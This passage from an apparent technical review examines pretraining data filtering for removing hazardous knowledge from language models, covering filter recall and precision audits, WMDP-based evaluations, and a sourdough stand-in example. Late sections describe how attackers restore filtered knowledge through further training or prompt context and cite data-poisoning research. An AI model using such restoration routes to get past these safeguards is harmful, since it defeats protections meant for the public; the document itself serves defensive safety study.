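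They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter deleted biology articles, and a strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The results show how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss, so a high figure is good for biology and bad elsewhere:

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
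|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Removable parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because they spent more of their training on general articles. Confining biology to removable parameters removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to related sciences than the strict filter, but it slightly reduced general knowledge. In the tests on stories, the method lost its advantage when the classifier found all the target text, so its value depends on how much a filter misses.

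Roland and colleagues extended the idea to separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. A developer could then give a virologist a version with only the virology module. With complete labels, the modules worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination, and used a fifth of the computation in their test. When they hid half of the labels, the models with unwanted modules removed were as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training. Models trained with ordinary filtering matched an unfiltered model 85% of the way through. Removing modules therefore worked better than filtering, but still left much of the knowledge in place.

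Glarou and Jaggi instead used flagged pages as negative examples. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of them. At 1 billion parameters, this raised the text needed to relearn medicine from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million. Mistakes do more harm with this method, because a harmless page flagged in error is removed from the ordinary training data and also used to make the model worse at predicting it.

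### Choosing a treatment for noisy and mixed pages

Page noise is a good reason to remove small units rather than whole pages. If the sidebar on the 800-word knitting page triggers the filter, deleting the page loses all 800 words, while token filtering might lose only the sourdough headlines. Dilution should be less of a problem too, since the classifier scores each token instead of averaging over the page. But Rathi and Radford trained and tested on fairly clean text, so a developer should check whether long menus change the token scores.

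Removing small units can also leave parts of a method in the corpus. A filter for sourdough baking might remove the sentences on feeding a starter but keep a table of weights because the table doesn't mention sourdough. For a severe hazard, removing the surrounding section or the whole page is safer, particularly if other pages cover the harmless material.

| Treatment | When it fits | Main risk |
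|---|---|---|
| Delete the page | Most of the page is hazardous, or the hazard is severe and the rest is easy to replace | Losing useful text, including pages flagged only for their menus |
| Cut the passage | A long page has one clearly separate hazardous section | Leaving steps or quantities outside the cut |
| Mask tokens | Target terms are scattered through useful text that needs its full context | Learning from the hazardous words in that context |
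| Replace tokens | Target terms are scattered and removal matters more than fluent context | Breaking up useful sentences |
| Rewrite the page | The harm lies in the attitude or framing, as with hate speech | Preserving a dangerous method |
| Confine to removable parameters | Many labels are uncertain, or approved users need a version with the knowledge | A more complex training process, tested only on fairly small models |

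A developer can combine these treatments, for example by deleting mostly hazardous pages and replacing hazardous tokens on the mixed pages that remain. The token classifier then has to run on every page the page filter keeps, because page-level scores tend to miss short passages.

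## Measuring recall and precision on real web pages

Each of these treatments works only on the text that the filter flags, so a developer needs to know how much the filter misses and how much it flags by mistake. Most labelled test sets contain a far higher proportion of hazardous pages than the web does, which makes precision look much better than it will be in use. Recall is hard to measure because someone has to find the hazardous pages the filter missed.

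### The effect of rare hazards on precision

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pages and 1,000 of them explain how to keep a sourdough starter, a base rate of 0.1%. The filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7%. On a balanced test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless pages, the same filter would flag 950 and 10, for a precision of 99%. The general formula, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, is:

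precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

To reach a precision of 50% in this corpus, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%. If the rate stayed at 1% and the hazard were ten times rarer, precision would be 0.9%.

If a developer publishes a filter's recall and false positive rate, readers can calculate its precision for any base rate. This works only if the harmless test pages resemble those in the corpus. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, for instance, flagged a much larger share of harmless documents in a test set with many biology papers than it did on the web.

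Low precision may be acceptable, since the 9,990 harmless pages flagged are only 1% of this corpus. Precision is also easy to measure. If people label 400 random flagged pages, they will find about 35 hazardous ones, which is enough to estimate precision to within about three percentage points.

### Why recall needs so many labels

The 50 missed pages are among the 989,060 that the filter let through. A random sample of 10,000 of these would contain 0.5 missed pages on average, and about 60% of such samples would contain none. Finding none is only weak evidence of high recall, because at 95% confidence it is consistent with nearly 300 missed pages, or a recall of 76%. Finding one would give an estimate of about 99 missed pages and a recall of 91%.

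Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample of that size is enough to estimate elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points. In the sourdough corpus, two percent of the unflagged pages is nearly 20,000 pages, or 20 times the total number of hazardous pages.

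Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random pages needed to estimate recall grows in proportion to 1 ÷ *b*. For a margin of *w* at 95% confidence, it is:

N = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ (w² × b)

For a recall of 95% and a margin of five points, this gives about 73,000 pages. At a minute per page, one person would need about 30 working weeks to label them. A developer who cannot estimate the recall in advance has to allow for the worst case, a recall of 50%. Yang and colleagues estimate that this case requires roughly 385 relevant documents, and finding that many here would take about 385,000 random pages.

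Showing that recall is above some minimum takes fewer labels. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) gives 14 relevant documents as the smallest random sample that can establish a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. The filter has to find all 14, which a filter with a recall of exactly 80% would do only 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Establishing a recall of 95% in the same way would take at least 59 hazardous pages, all of which the filter must find, and so about 59,000 random pages if one in 1,000 is hazardous. A filter with a true recall of 95% would fail the 80% test about half the time, because it would miss at least one of the 14 pages.

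Labelling mistakes can also make recall look much lower than it is. If a labeller wrongly marks one harmless page in a thousand as hazardous, a sample of 10,000 unflagged pages will contain, on average, ten false misses and 0.5 real ones. The estimated recall would be about 48% instead of 95%. A second expert should check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

### Sampling by score

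Most missed pages probably have scores just below the threshold, so a developer can label more pages there and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose the 50 missed pages fall into three score bands:

| Score band | Pages | Missed hazards | Pages labelled | Hazards expected in sample | Pages each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,060 | 40 | 3,000 | 13.2 | 3 |
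| Middle | 80,000 | 6 | 3,000 | 0.2 | 27 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 225 |

Labelling 10,000 pages now finds about 13 missed hazards instead of 0.5. If all 13 come from the top band, the estimate is 13 × 3 = 39 missed pages, for a recall of 96%. Marchant and Rubinstein also label in batches, using each batch's results to decide which pages to draw next. They compared their method with four others in seven test cases, and it was the best or close to it in all but one.

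The weighting gives the right answer on average over many samples, but a developer usually draws only one. Suppose the filter tends to miss methods described in everyday language, and 30 of the 50 missed pages are in the lowest band. Most samples would contain none of those 30, and the estimated recall would be about 98%. Occasionally a sample would contain one, which would count as 225 pages and lower the estimate to about 79%.

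Developers can group pages for sampling by similarity instead of by classifier score. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a paper on measuring classifiers for rare categories, describes methods that divide a collection into groups of similar items and sample from each, so that the sample covers the whole collection. The developer of a hazard filter could sample forum posts, scanned documents and translations separately.

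Recall can also be estimated without extra labels. Yang and colleagues treat each document's score as the probability that it is relevant, then divide the total for the reviewed documents by the total for the whole collection. A developer could do the same with flagged pages, but small errors in low scores add up. If the unflagged sourdough pages had an average score of 0.001, the estimate would be 989 missed pages instead of 50. Even with the correct figure of 950 for the flagged pages, estimated recall would be 49%.

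### Planting known passages

A developer can measure recall without searching for rare hazardous pages by inserting known hazardous passages into copies of real pages and counting how many of those pages the filter flags. With 200 inserted passages and a recall of 95%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The developer can also place the same passage at the top of a page, in the middle or after a long menu, and compare recall across positions.

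The developer should insert the passages into the HTML before extraction. If the extractor then deletes one, they should count it separately, because the filter did not miss it and the model will not train on it.

Testing a filter on passages planted in web pages will probably overstate recall, because the passages come from a collection the developer already has and may resemble the filter's training examples. Passages from sources not used to train the filter are a fairer test. Planted passages can also stand out from the rest of the page. Instructions for feeding a sourdough starter would be out of place in a guide to income tax, whereas a travel diarist who included them would lead up to them. Planting passages in pages on related subjects, such as baking with commercial yeast, reduces this problem.

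Yang and colleagues describe a recall test from legal review that uses real documents. Reviewers sample at random until they have found ten relevant documents, hide those ten from the search system, and keep searching until the system has found them all again. Random sampling avoids the bias of a hand-picked collection, but if only 0.1% of pages were hazardous, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 pages to find ten. Even if a hazard filter then found all ten, this would show only that its recall was at least 74%.

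The developer has to keep planted pages out of the training corpus. Test documents can easily stay in a dataset after they are no longer needed. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, researchers added 60,000 documents for planned experiments on data poisoning and other topics. They did not run those experiments, but the documents remain in the released training data.

### Comparing independent filters

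Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two filters can do the same for hazardous pages:

total ≈ (hazards found by A × hazards found by B) ÷ hazards found by both

Suppose filter A finds 950 hazardous pages, filter B finds 800, and 760 of those are the same pages. The estimated total number of hazardous pages is 950 × 800 ÷ 760 = 1,000, so A has an estimated recall of 95%. People have to check the flagged pages first, or a sample of them, because the counts in the formula must exclude false positives.

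The estimate also assumes that the two filters make unrelated errors. In practice, both may find the obvious pages and miss the plain-language ones. If this raised the overlap from 760 to 790, the estimated total would fall to 962 and A's recall would appear to be 99%. Two classifiers trained on labels from the same language model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A keyword list and a classifier built from different examples would be a better pair.

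*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies related population estimates to document review. It tests an optimistic stopping rule, based on the best estimate of the number of relevant documents, and a conservative one, based on that estimate's 95% confidence interval. The conservative rule is the better model for a weapons filter, although a confidence interval doesn't correct for errors that the filters share.

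Filters that look for different things cause the opposite bias, making the formula overestimate the number of harmful sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two older abuse classifiers on the same web text. A fastText model flagged 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 2,155. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText model flagged. From these figures, the formula would estimate about 6,000 harmful sentences. But much of the disagreement may come from the classifiers' different definitions of harm, in which case both missed fewer harmful sentences than the formula suggests.

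### Recall by page, passage and token

Recall also depends on what the developer counts. Suppose a test set has ten hazardous pages. One is a baking manual with 11 sourdough passages totalling 9,100 words, and each of the other nine has a single passage of 100 words. Two filters could give these results:

| Filter | Recall by page | Recall by passage | Recall by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only the manual | 1 of 10 (10%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 9,100 of 10,000 (91%) |
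| Flags only the nine short passages | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 900 of 10,000 (9%) |

Either filter could have a headline recall of about 90% and still leave complete methods in the corpus. Recall by passage is the most useful of the three measures, because a model could learn a method from a single passage. It is also harder to calculate, since experts have to mark where each passage begins and ends.

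The amount of hazardous text left after filtering also depends on whether whole pages or only flagged passages are removed. If a page has four hazardous passages and the filter flags one, deleting the page removes all four, while cutting the flagged passage leaves three. Recall by page would be 100% in both cases.

Precision also depends on whether it is measured by document or by token. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the document classifier had an F1 of 0.941 on educational web pages, compared with 0.894 for the token classifier. The higher score doesn't mean document filtering is more accurate, because the two scores use different labels and half of the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical. A filter that nearly always identifies a page's subject correctly can therefore have a token-level precision of about 50%.

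### An audit of the SafeLM classifier

The safety classifier from Maini and colleagues shows how results on labelled pages can differ from results on a large corpus. They tested several filters on pages from FineWeb-Edu, using scores from GPT-4o-mini on their 0-to-5 severity scale as the correct answers:

| Filter | Recall, scores 1 and above | Recall, scores 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker used for The Pile | 3% | 9% |
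| Llama Guard, a chatbot safety filter | 10% | 26% |
| SafeLM classifier, large version | 89% | 66% |
| Smaller SafeLM classifier combined with Qwen 2.5-7B | 95% | 75% |

Both SafeLM filters did far better than the older tools, but they missed between a quarter and a third of the more serious pages. Some of the missed pages may have received a score of 1 or 2, which would still count as a detection in the first column. The results table does not include precision.

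*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* later ran the large version on a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens. The large version gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or above, including 1.0% with the top score of 5. The paper then used Claude Opus 4.6 to rescore samples of the flagged pages.

Claude scored 975 pages that the classifier had given a 5. It gave only 2.7% of them a 5 and rated 61% benign (0 or 1). The benign pages included domain ownership records, search-engine spam, lists of piracy keywords, safety data sheets and source code. The domain records may have scored high with the classifier because they list names and addresses, and the severity scale gives leaked personal data a 5.

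The classifier did little better on milder pages. Claude lowered 85% of the classifier's scores of 3 and 98% of its scores of 4. Given the share of documents at each score, the filter's precision at a threshold of 3 was at most about 40%, if Claude's scores are right. No people checked the scores in this audit, so it measures how well two models agree.

The researchers used the classifier to choose pages for added ethical commentary, so a false positive did little harm. The same errors matter more for their comparison model, which did not learn from any page scoring 3 or above. This excluded 5.5% of the tokens, and much of that text was probably harmless, so the model's results are a poor guide to what an accurate filter would do.

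The audit gives little information about recall because it sampled only pages scoring 3 or above, leaving the other 95.3% of documents unchecked. Claude raised three of the 1,000 sampled pages from a score of 3 or 4 to a 5, which is reassuring only about pages already flagged. The audit's figures suggest that severe pages above the threshold make up about 0.04% of all documents. If only one in 5,000 of the unflagged documents were also severe, the classifier would have missed a third of all severe pages.

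### Who disappears from the corpus

A filter's overall false positive rate can be low despite heavy losses in one subject. Suppose 10,000 of the million pages are harmless pages about baking with commercial yeast, and 6,000 of them are among the 9,990 false positives. The filter would remove 60% of these baking pages even though its overall false positive rate is only 1%.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested older filters and measured similarly uneven losses in mentions of people, whom they identified by matching names to a database built from Wikidata. They used five samples of about 103,000 English documents each and reported the share of mentions that each of seven filters removed. The label "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

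| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier, used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for The Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
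| Quality, by similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, by similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed women more often than men, though the gap for Perspective was tiny. The two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, removed men more often.

Not all of these removals were mistakes. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, and a developer may well want to exclude pornography. Other removals look accidental, since the five most frequent matches from the HateBase list included "married to" and "of white", which can easily appear in an ordinary biography. The researchers did not have people judge which removals were wrong, so the table shows who was removed but not the false positive rate for each group. It also covers only people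 with a Wikipedia page and misses groups that a text mentions without naming anyone.

The quality filters did not compensate for gaps in the harm filters. The quality filter based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text afterwards.

A weapons filter would most affect vaccine researchers, toxicologists and laboratory safety officers, because it would be more likely to remove pages by or about them. Its developer should report false positives for each of these fields, and recall for each subdomain of the hazard. Glarou and Jaggi list false positives and missed subdomains among the questions their filtering experiments leave open.

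### A test protocol

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Fix the labelling guideline, extractor, filter and threshold before drawing any test pages.
2. Draw 1,000 flagged pages at random and 10,000 unflagged pages by score band and type of page, recording each page's chance of selection. Allow for shared templates when calculating margins of error, since 50 pages from one site may all repeat a single mistake.
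3. Have experts mark the main content and every hazardous passage without seeing the scores. Have a second expert check each apparent miss.
4. Score every page with and without its page noise.
5. Plant 200 passages from sources that the filter's training did not use, and score those pages both ways too.
6. Run a second filter built from different examples, and label a sample of the pages that only it flags.
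7. Report recall by page and by passage, precision at the corpus's own base rate, and false positives by subject, all with margins of error. Add recall by token if the filter removes tokens.

For the sourdough filter, the main results might look like this:

| Measure | Main content only | Text as extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous pages flagged, of 1,000 | 950 | 900 |
| Harmless pages flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 14,100 |
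| Recall by page | 95% | 90% |
| Recall by passage | 93% | 85% |
| Precision | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Planted passages found, of 200 | 196 | 190 |

If the model will train on the text as extracted, the right-hand column shows how well the filter will perform. Comparing it with the left-hand column shows how much the developer could gain from better extraction. In this example, page noise makes the filter miss a net 50 more hazardous pages and adds 4,110 false positives.

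The filter finds 98% of the planted passages in clean text but only 93% of the naturally occurring ones, and the gap is wider in noisy text. The planted passages are probably too easy to detect, so the developer should estimate recall from the sampled pages and use the planted passages only to compare extractors or find out which kinds of noise reduce recall the most.

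## Testing the filter by training models on what remains

Researchers can test a filter by training one model on the full corpus and an otherwise identical model on the filtered corpus, then asking both the same questions. This is more direct than counting the hazardous pages the filter missed, because a count doesn't show how much a model would learn from them. Suppose the first model correctly answers 70% of questions about keeping a sourdough starter and the second 40%, while both correctly answer 80% of questions about baking with commercial yeast. The filter has then removed much of the target knowledge without reducing knowledge of a neighbouring subject.

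The model trained on filtered text and the one trained on unfiltered text need the same amount of text, since a model trained on less would probably do worse at everything. The developer must therefore replace whatever the filter removed, and the choice of replacement affects the result. If the filter removes sourdough guides, general bread-making articles may restore some of the lost baking knowledge, but car reviews won't. Training runs also vary by chance, so a gap of a point or two between single models is weak evidence that the filter had an effect.

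The main drawback of testing a filter by training models is cost. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, so a developer can't repeat the test for every change to a threshold or an extractor.

### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues used this test to choose between filters for CBRN content. They built six classifiers:

- a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples
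- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful
- two versions of the method that compares a specialised model's predictions with an ordinary model's
- a fastText classifier
- a count of listed names, divided by the length of the document

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the same model without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. The researchers left the name count out of this comparison because it covers only some kinds of harm.

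Sonnet needed too much computation to process the whole corpus, so the small model scored every document. The researchers tried it alone, with the name count flagging further documents, and with Sonnet as a second step. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch and compared their scores:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

A relative score of 1 means that filtering had no effect on the score, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. The small classifier alone lowered the score on hazardous questions. Adding the name count brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that the count flags. Adding Sonnet, the classifier with the best F1, reversed the effect, and the filtered models scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the unfiltered ones.

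Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from examples. The synthetic test was easy in one respect, because each document answered a single exam question and none resembled a travel diary with one hazardous paragraph or an article surrounded by navigation menus.

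Sonnet could have weakened the two-step filter by wrongly clearing documents that the small model had flagged, but this doesn't explain why hazardous knowledge rose. Those errors would not have exposed the filtered model to more hazardous text than the unfiltered model, so its score should have been no higher. The excess may come from chance or from the replacement documents, which the researchers drew from a larger pool and which could have included useful science.

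### What a one-third cut means

For their main result, Chen and colleagues used the small classifier alone with a threshold of 0.939. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions have four choices, so guessing gives 25%. The filter therefore cut the margin above chance from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, which is a reduction of a third and a relative score of 0.67.

If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from among four options, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4. By that formula, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model about 7.7%, a drop of about four percentage points.

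The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, so the estimate of the fraction removed by filtering is imprecise. Both accuracies have a margin of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. Filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code or prose. Mathematics results were noisier, with filtering lowering scores at some thresholds and raising them at others.

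### Strict and lenient filters at 6.9 billion parameters

Filtering had more room to lower scores in *Deep Ignorance*. Its models each have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in annealing. The researchers chose that total because it brought the unfiltered model's accuracy above 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

The strict filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, in both the main phase and annealing. The lenient filter did the same in the main phase, but in annealing it kept flagged documents that the ModernBERT classifier cleared.

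O'Brien and colleagues also made the test harder, because guessing from the answer choices alone can inflate WMDP scores. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three larger language models given only the answer choices, without the questions, got between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868.

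They also made a version with no choices in the prompt. It measures how probable the model finds each possible answer after the question, adjusts for the answer's length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This worked for 1,076 questions. The results were:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
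| Easily guessed questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| No choices in the prompt | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks, including MMLU | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder multiple-choice questions, the strict filter cut the margin above chance by 42% and the lenient one cut it by half. When the prompt listed no choices, the strict filter removed the whole margin and the lenient one removed 84% of it. The filters therefore look moderately or almost completely effective, depending on the question format.

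The lenient filter's higher general average is probably not a real improvement. Nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered baseline scores 51.9% on LAMBADA, so results on that test vary a good deal.

The researchers never published the classifier's accuracy, but another run gives some information about it. They trained a model with both stages applied throughout, so the classifier returned many blocklisted documents to the main corpus as well. Averaged over the two harder tests, this model scored 30.5%, against 29.9% under the strict filter, so the documents the classifier cleared apparently contained little of the knowledge WMDP tests. The comparison gives no information about documents the blocklist missed, because both models trained on those.

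### What multiple-choice tests can hide

Some of the harder questions can still be guessed. The researchers dropped a question only if all three models answered it correctly without reading it, so questions that one or two of them guessed stayed in. Based on the published scores, the three models would average about 30% on the remaining 868 questions by guessing this way. The filtered models' scores of 34–35% are therefore closer to what guessing can achieve than the 25% chance level suggests, although smaller models may be worse at this kind of guessing.

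A failed experiment shows that test scores can be a loose measure of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers so that the technical content was false, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. They expected scores to fall, but in most of the tests scores were more likely to rise. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that familiarity with the vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

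An experiment ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored low because filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. After extra training on 98,764 documents in that format, the unfiltered model and the leniently filtered model each gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

A more serious limitation is that the filter's blocklist takes some of its terms from papers that experts also used to write WMDP questions. A low WMDP score is good evidence that the filter removed the knowledge in those papers and similar text, but weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover, which the blocklist would also be more likely to miss. Chen and colleagues also used WMDP twice, first to generate the harmful documents for their classifier test and then to evaluate the trained models.

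WMDP tests facts, but using a dangerous method also requires planning, adapting to what is available and fixing mistakes. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, much of the difference between document and token filtering did not show up on multiple-choice exams. A developer should therefore include free-text questions in the test and have experts judge whether the answers would work. For the sourdough filter, the developer would ask the model how to rescue a starter that has stopped rising, as well as asking it to pick the right flour from a list of four.

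### Putting the knowledge back

If a model's weights are public, a low score on hazardous knowledge matters only if further training can't easily raise it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous papers, whereas earlier safeguards tended to fail within a few hundred steps.

However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of 10,000 steps takes only about 10 processor-hours, or $50. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting suitable text is the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker who already has a good collection of papers wouldn't face that cost.

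Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood more than ten times as much further training as models protected by circuit breaking. Two later studies found filtering harder to undo than RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal representation of unwanted text, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the setting. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to restore the lost performance. It took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering and 92 million after strict filtering. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing token replacement took 13 times as many.

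An attacker can also put hazardous information in the prompt instead of training the model on it, because filtered models can still use what they are given there. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from paper abstracts. The abstracts contained the answers, so the test measured reading more than reasoning. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it is a useful addition to filtering. No combination of defences held up when the model was trained further and then given the abstract in the prompt.

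O'Brien has since warned that some companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models become more capable.

### A 2026 test on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that predict the amino acids in proteins instead of words. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes filtering as the safeguard that developers of biological models rely on. Public databases record which proteins come from viruses, so Maiwald and colleagues could remove those proteins without needing a classifier to judge each one, as filtering web text does.

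Researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. One test was predicting how mutations affect a protein. Unfiltered models got considerably better at this for viral proteins as they grew. Filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter therefore became more effective as models grew, with almost no loss on other proteins.

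Average scores hid large differences between virus families. Retroviridae accounted for about 78% of the drop in the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict viral sequences, and scores for two other families hardly changed on the mutation test. A filter for web text could likewise do well on average while having almost no effect on one type of hazard, so developers should report scores for each type separately.

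Restoring the lost performance took more computation in larger models, but even the largest needed only 12–20 hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of $47–79. These prices don't carry over to language models, but as in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering worked well until someone had both the model's weights and the missing data.

### How much missed text restores the knowledge

No study has found an amount of hazardous text that a filter can safely miss. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately left some of the target text in the corpus.

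Shilov and colleagues filtered Spanish out of a set of bilingual children's stories and trained models on what remained. The Spanish text came to about 720 million tokens, so a filter that missed 1% would leave about 7 million. That was enough to make the filtered model measurably better at Spanish than one trained with a perfect filter, and the effect of filtering weakened quickly as more Spanish got through. A language is an unusual target, though, because every Spanish sentence teaches some Spanish, whereas most sentences on a hazardous page don't contain the dangerous method.

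Roland and colleagues tested much lower recall on more realistic subjects. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four specialist subjects, including virology. When they hid half of the labels, about 20 million tokens on each subject got past the filter. Although that is only about 0.1% of the corpus, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one that was 85% of the way through training, so removing half of the specialist text removed far less than half of the knowledge.

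What a model learns from the text a filter misses depends on the amount of that text, which grows with the corpus even if the filter's recall stays the same. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from text about keeping a sourdough starter, and the filter removes 95% of that text. It would leave 2.5 million tokens on sourdough in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, and 75 million in a corpus of 15 trillion. A larger model may also need fewer examples to learn the same thing.

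Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour, to support this worry. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, which implies that larger models need more accurate filters. But attackers design those documents to be effective, while a missed web page may contain only part of a method.

In the three scaling experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but in two of them the filter missed little or nothing. Roland and colleagues used complete labels for their models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues had database records. Rathi and Radford found the same trend up to 1.8 billion parameters with an imperfect classifier, which had an error rate of 11% against their reference labels. That is the most encouraging result for a realistic filter, but 1.8 billion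 parameters is small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly extensive filtering.

A developer could measure how much missed content is tolerable by training several models with none, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of a set of harmless stand-in documents left in the data. Repeating the series at three or four model sizes would show whether the tolerable amount shrinks as models get larger. The developer could also vary which documents are left in, since ten copies of one complete guide could teach a model a very different amount than ten unrelated fragments, even though the page count is the same.

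### Can a filter spare nearby science?

Critics doubt that filtering can be precise enough, because the same biology supports both vaccines and weapons. *Open Technical Problems* raises a similar doubt about cybersecurity, where attack and defence need closely related skills. One person replying to O'Brien online argued that a capable model would work out the missing information from the chemistry and biology it knows, so a model that is easy to keep ignorant can't be very intelligent.

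O'Brien answers that Anthropic's researchers and the *Deep Ignorance* team reached the same broad conclusion by different methods. He concedes that their results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results, and calls for more public and fully transparent research.

Judging a negative result requires knowing how the filter worked and what text replaced the documents it removed. A keyword list alone will remove far more harmless science than a list followed by a classifier. The lenient filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept the amount of science in the annealing text steady. An experiment that replaced virology papers with ordinary web pages would probably show more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, even with an equally accurate filter.

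The positive results also have gaps. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college-level MMLU questions. They left out the questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP. That is reasonable for a test of harmless knowledge, but it excludes the subjects the filter was most likely to damage. Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and biology suffered most when they filtered too aggressively, although the threshold they chose caused no significant drop.

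The evidence supports the claim that a filter can remove much of the knowledge WMDP tests while leaving a small model with roughly undergraduate knowledge of biology. It doesn't show that the model could still help a vaccine researcher. To test that, a developer would need research-level questions on defensive work, written by people who had not seen the filter's rules.

The critic's argument about inference also remains open. The largest language models of known size in these tests have 6.9 billion parameters, and none were trained in long step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might reconstruct some of the removed content even if the filter were perfect.

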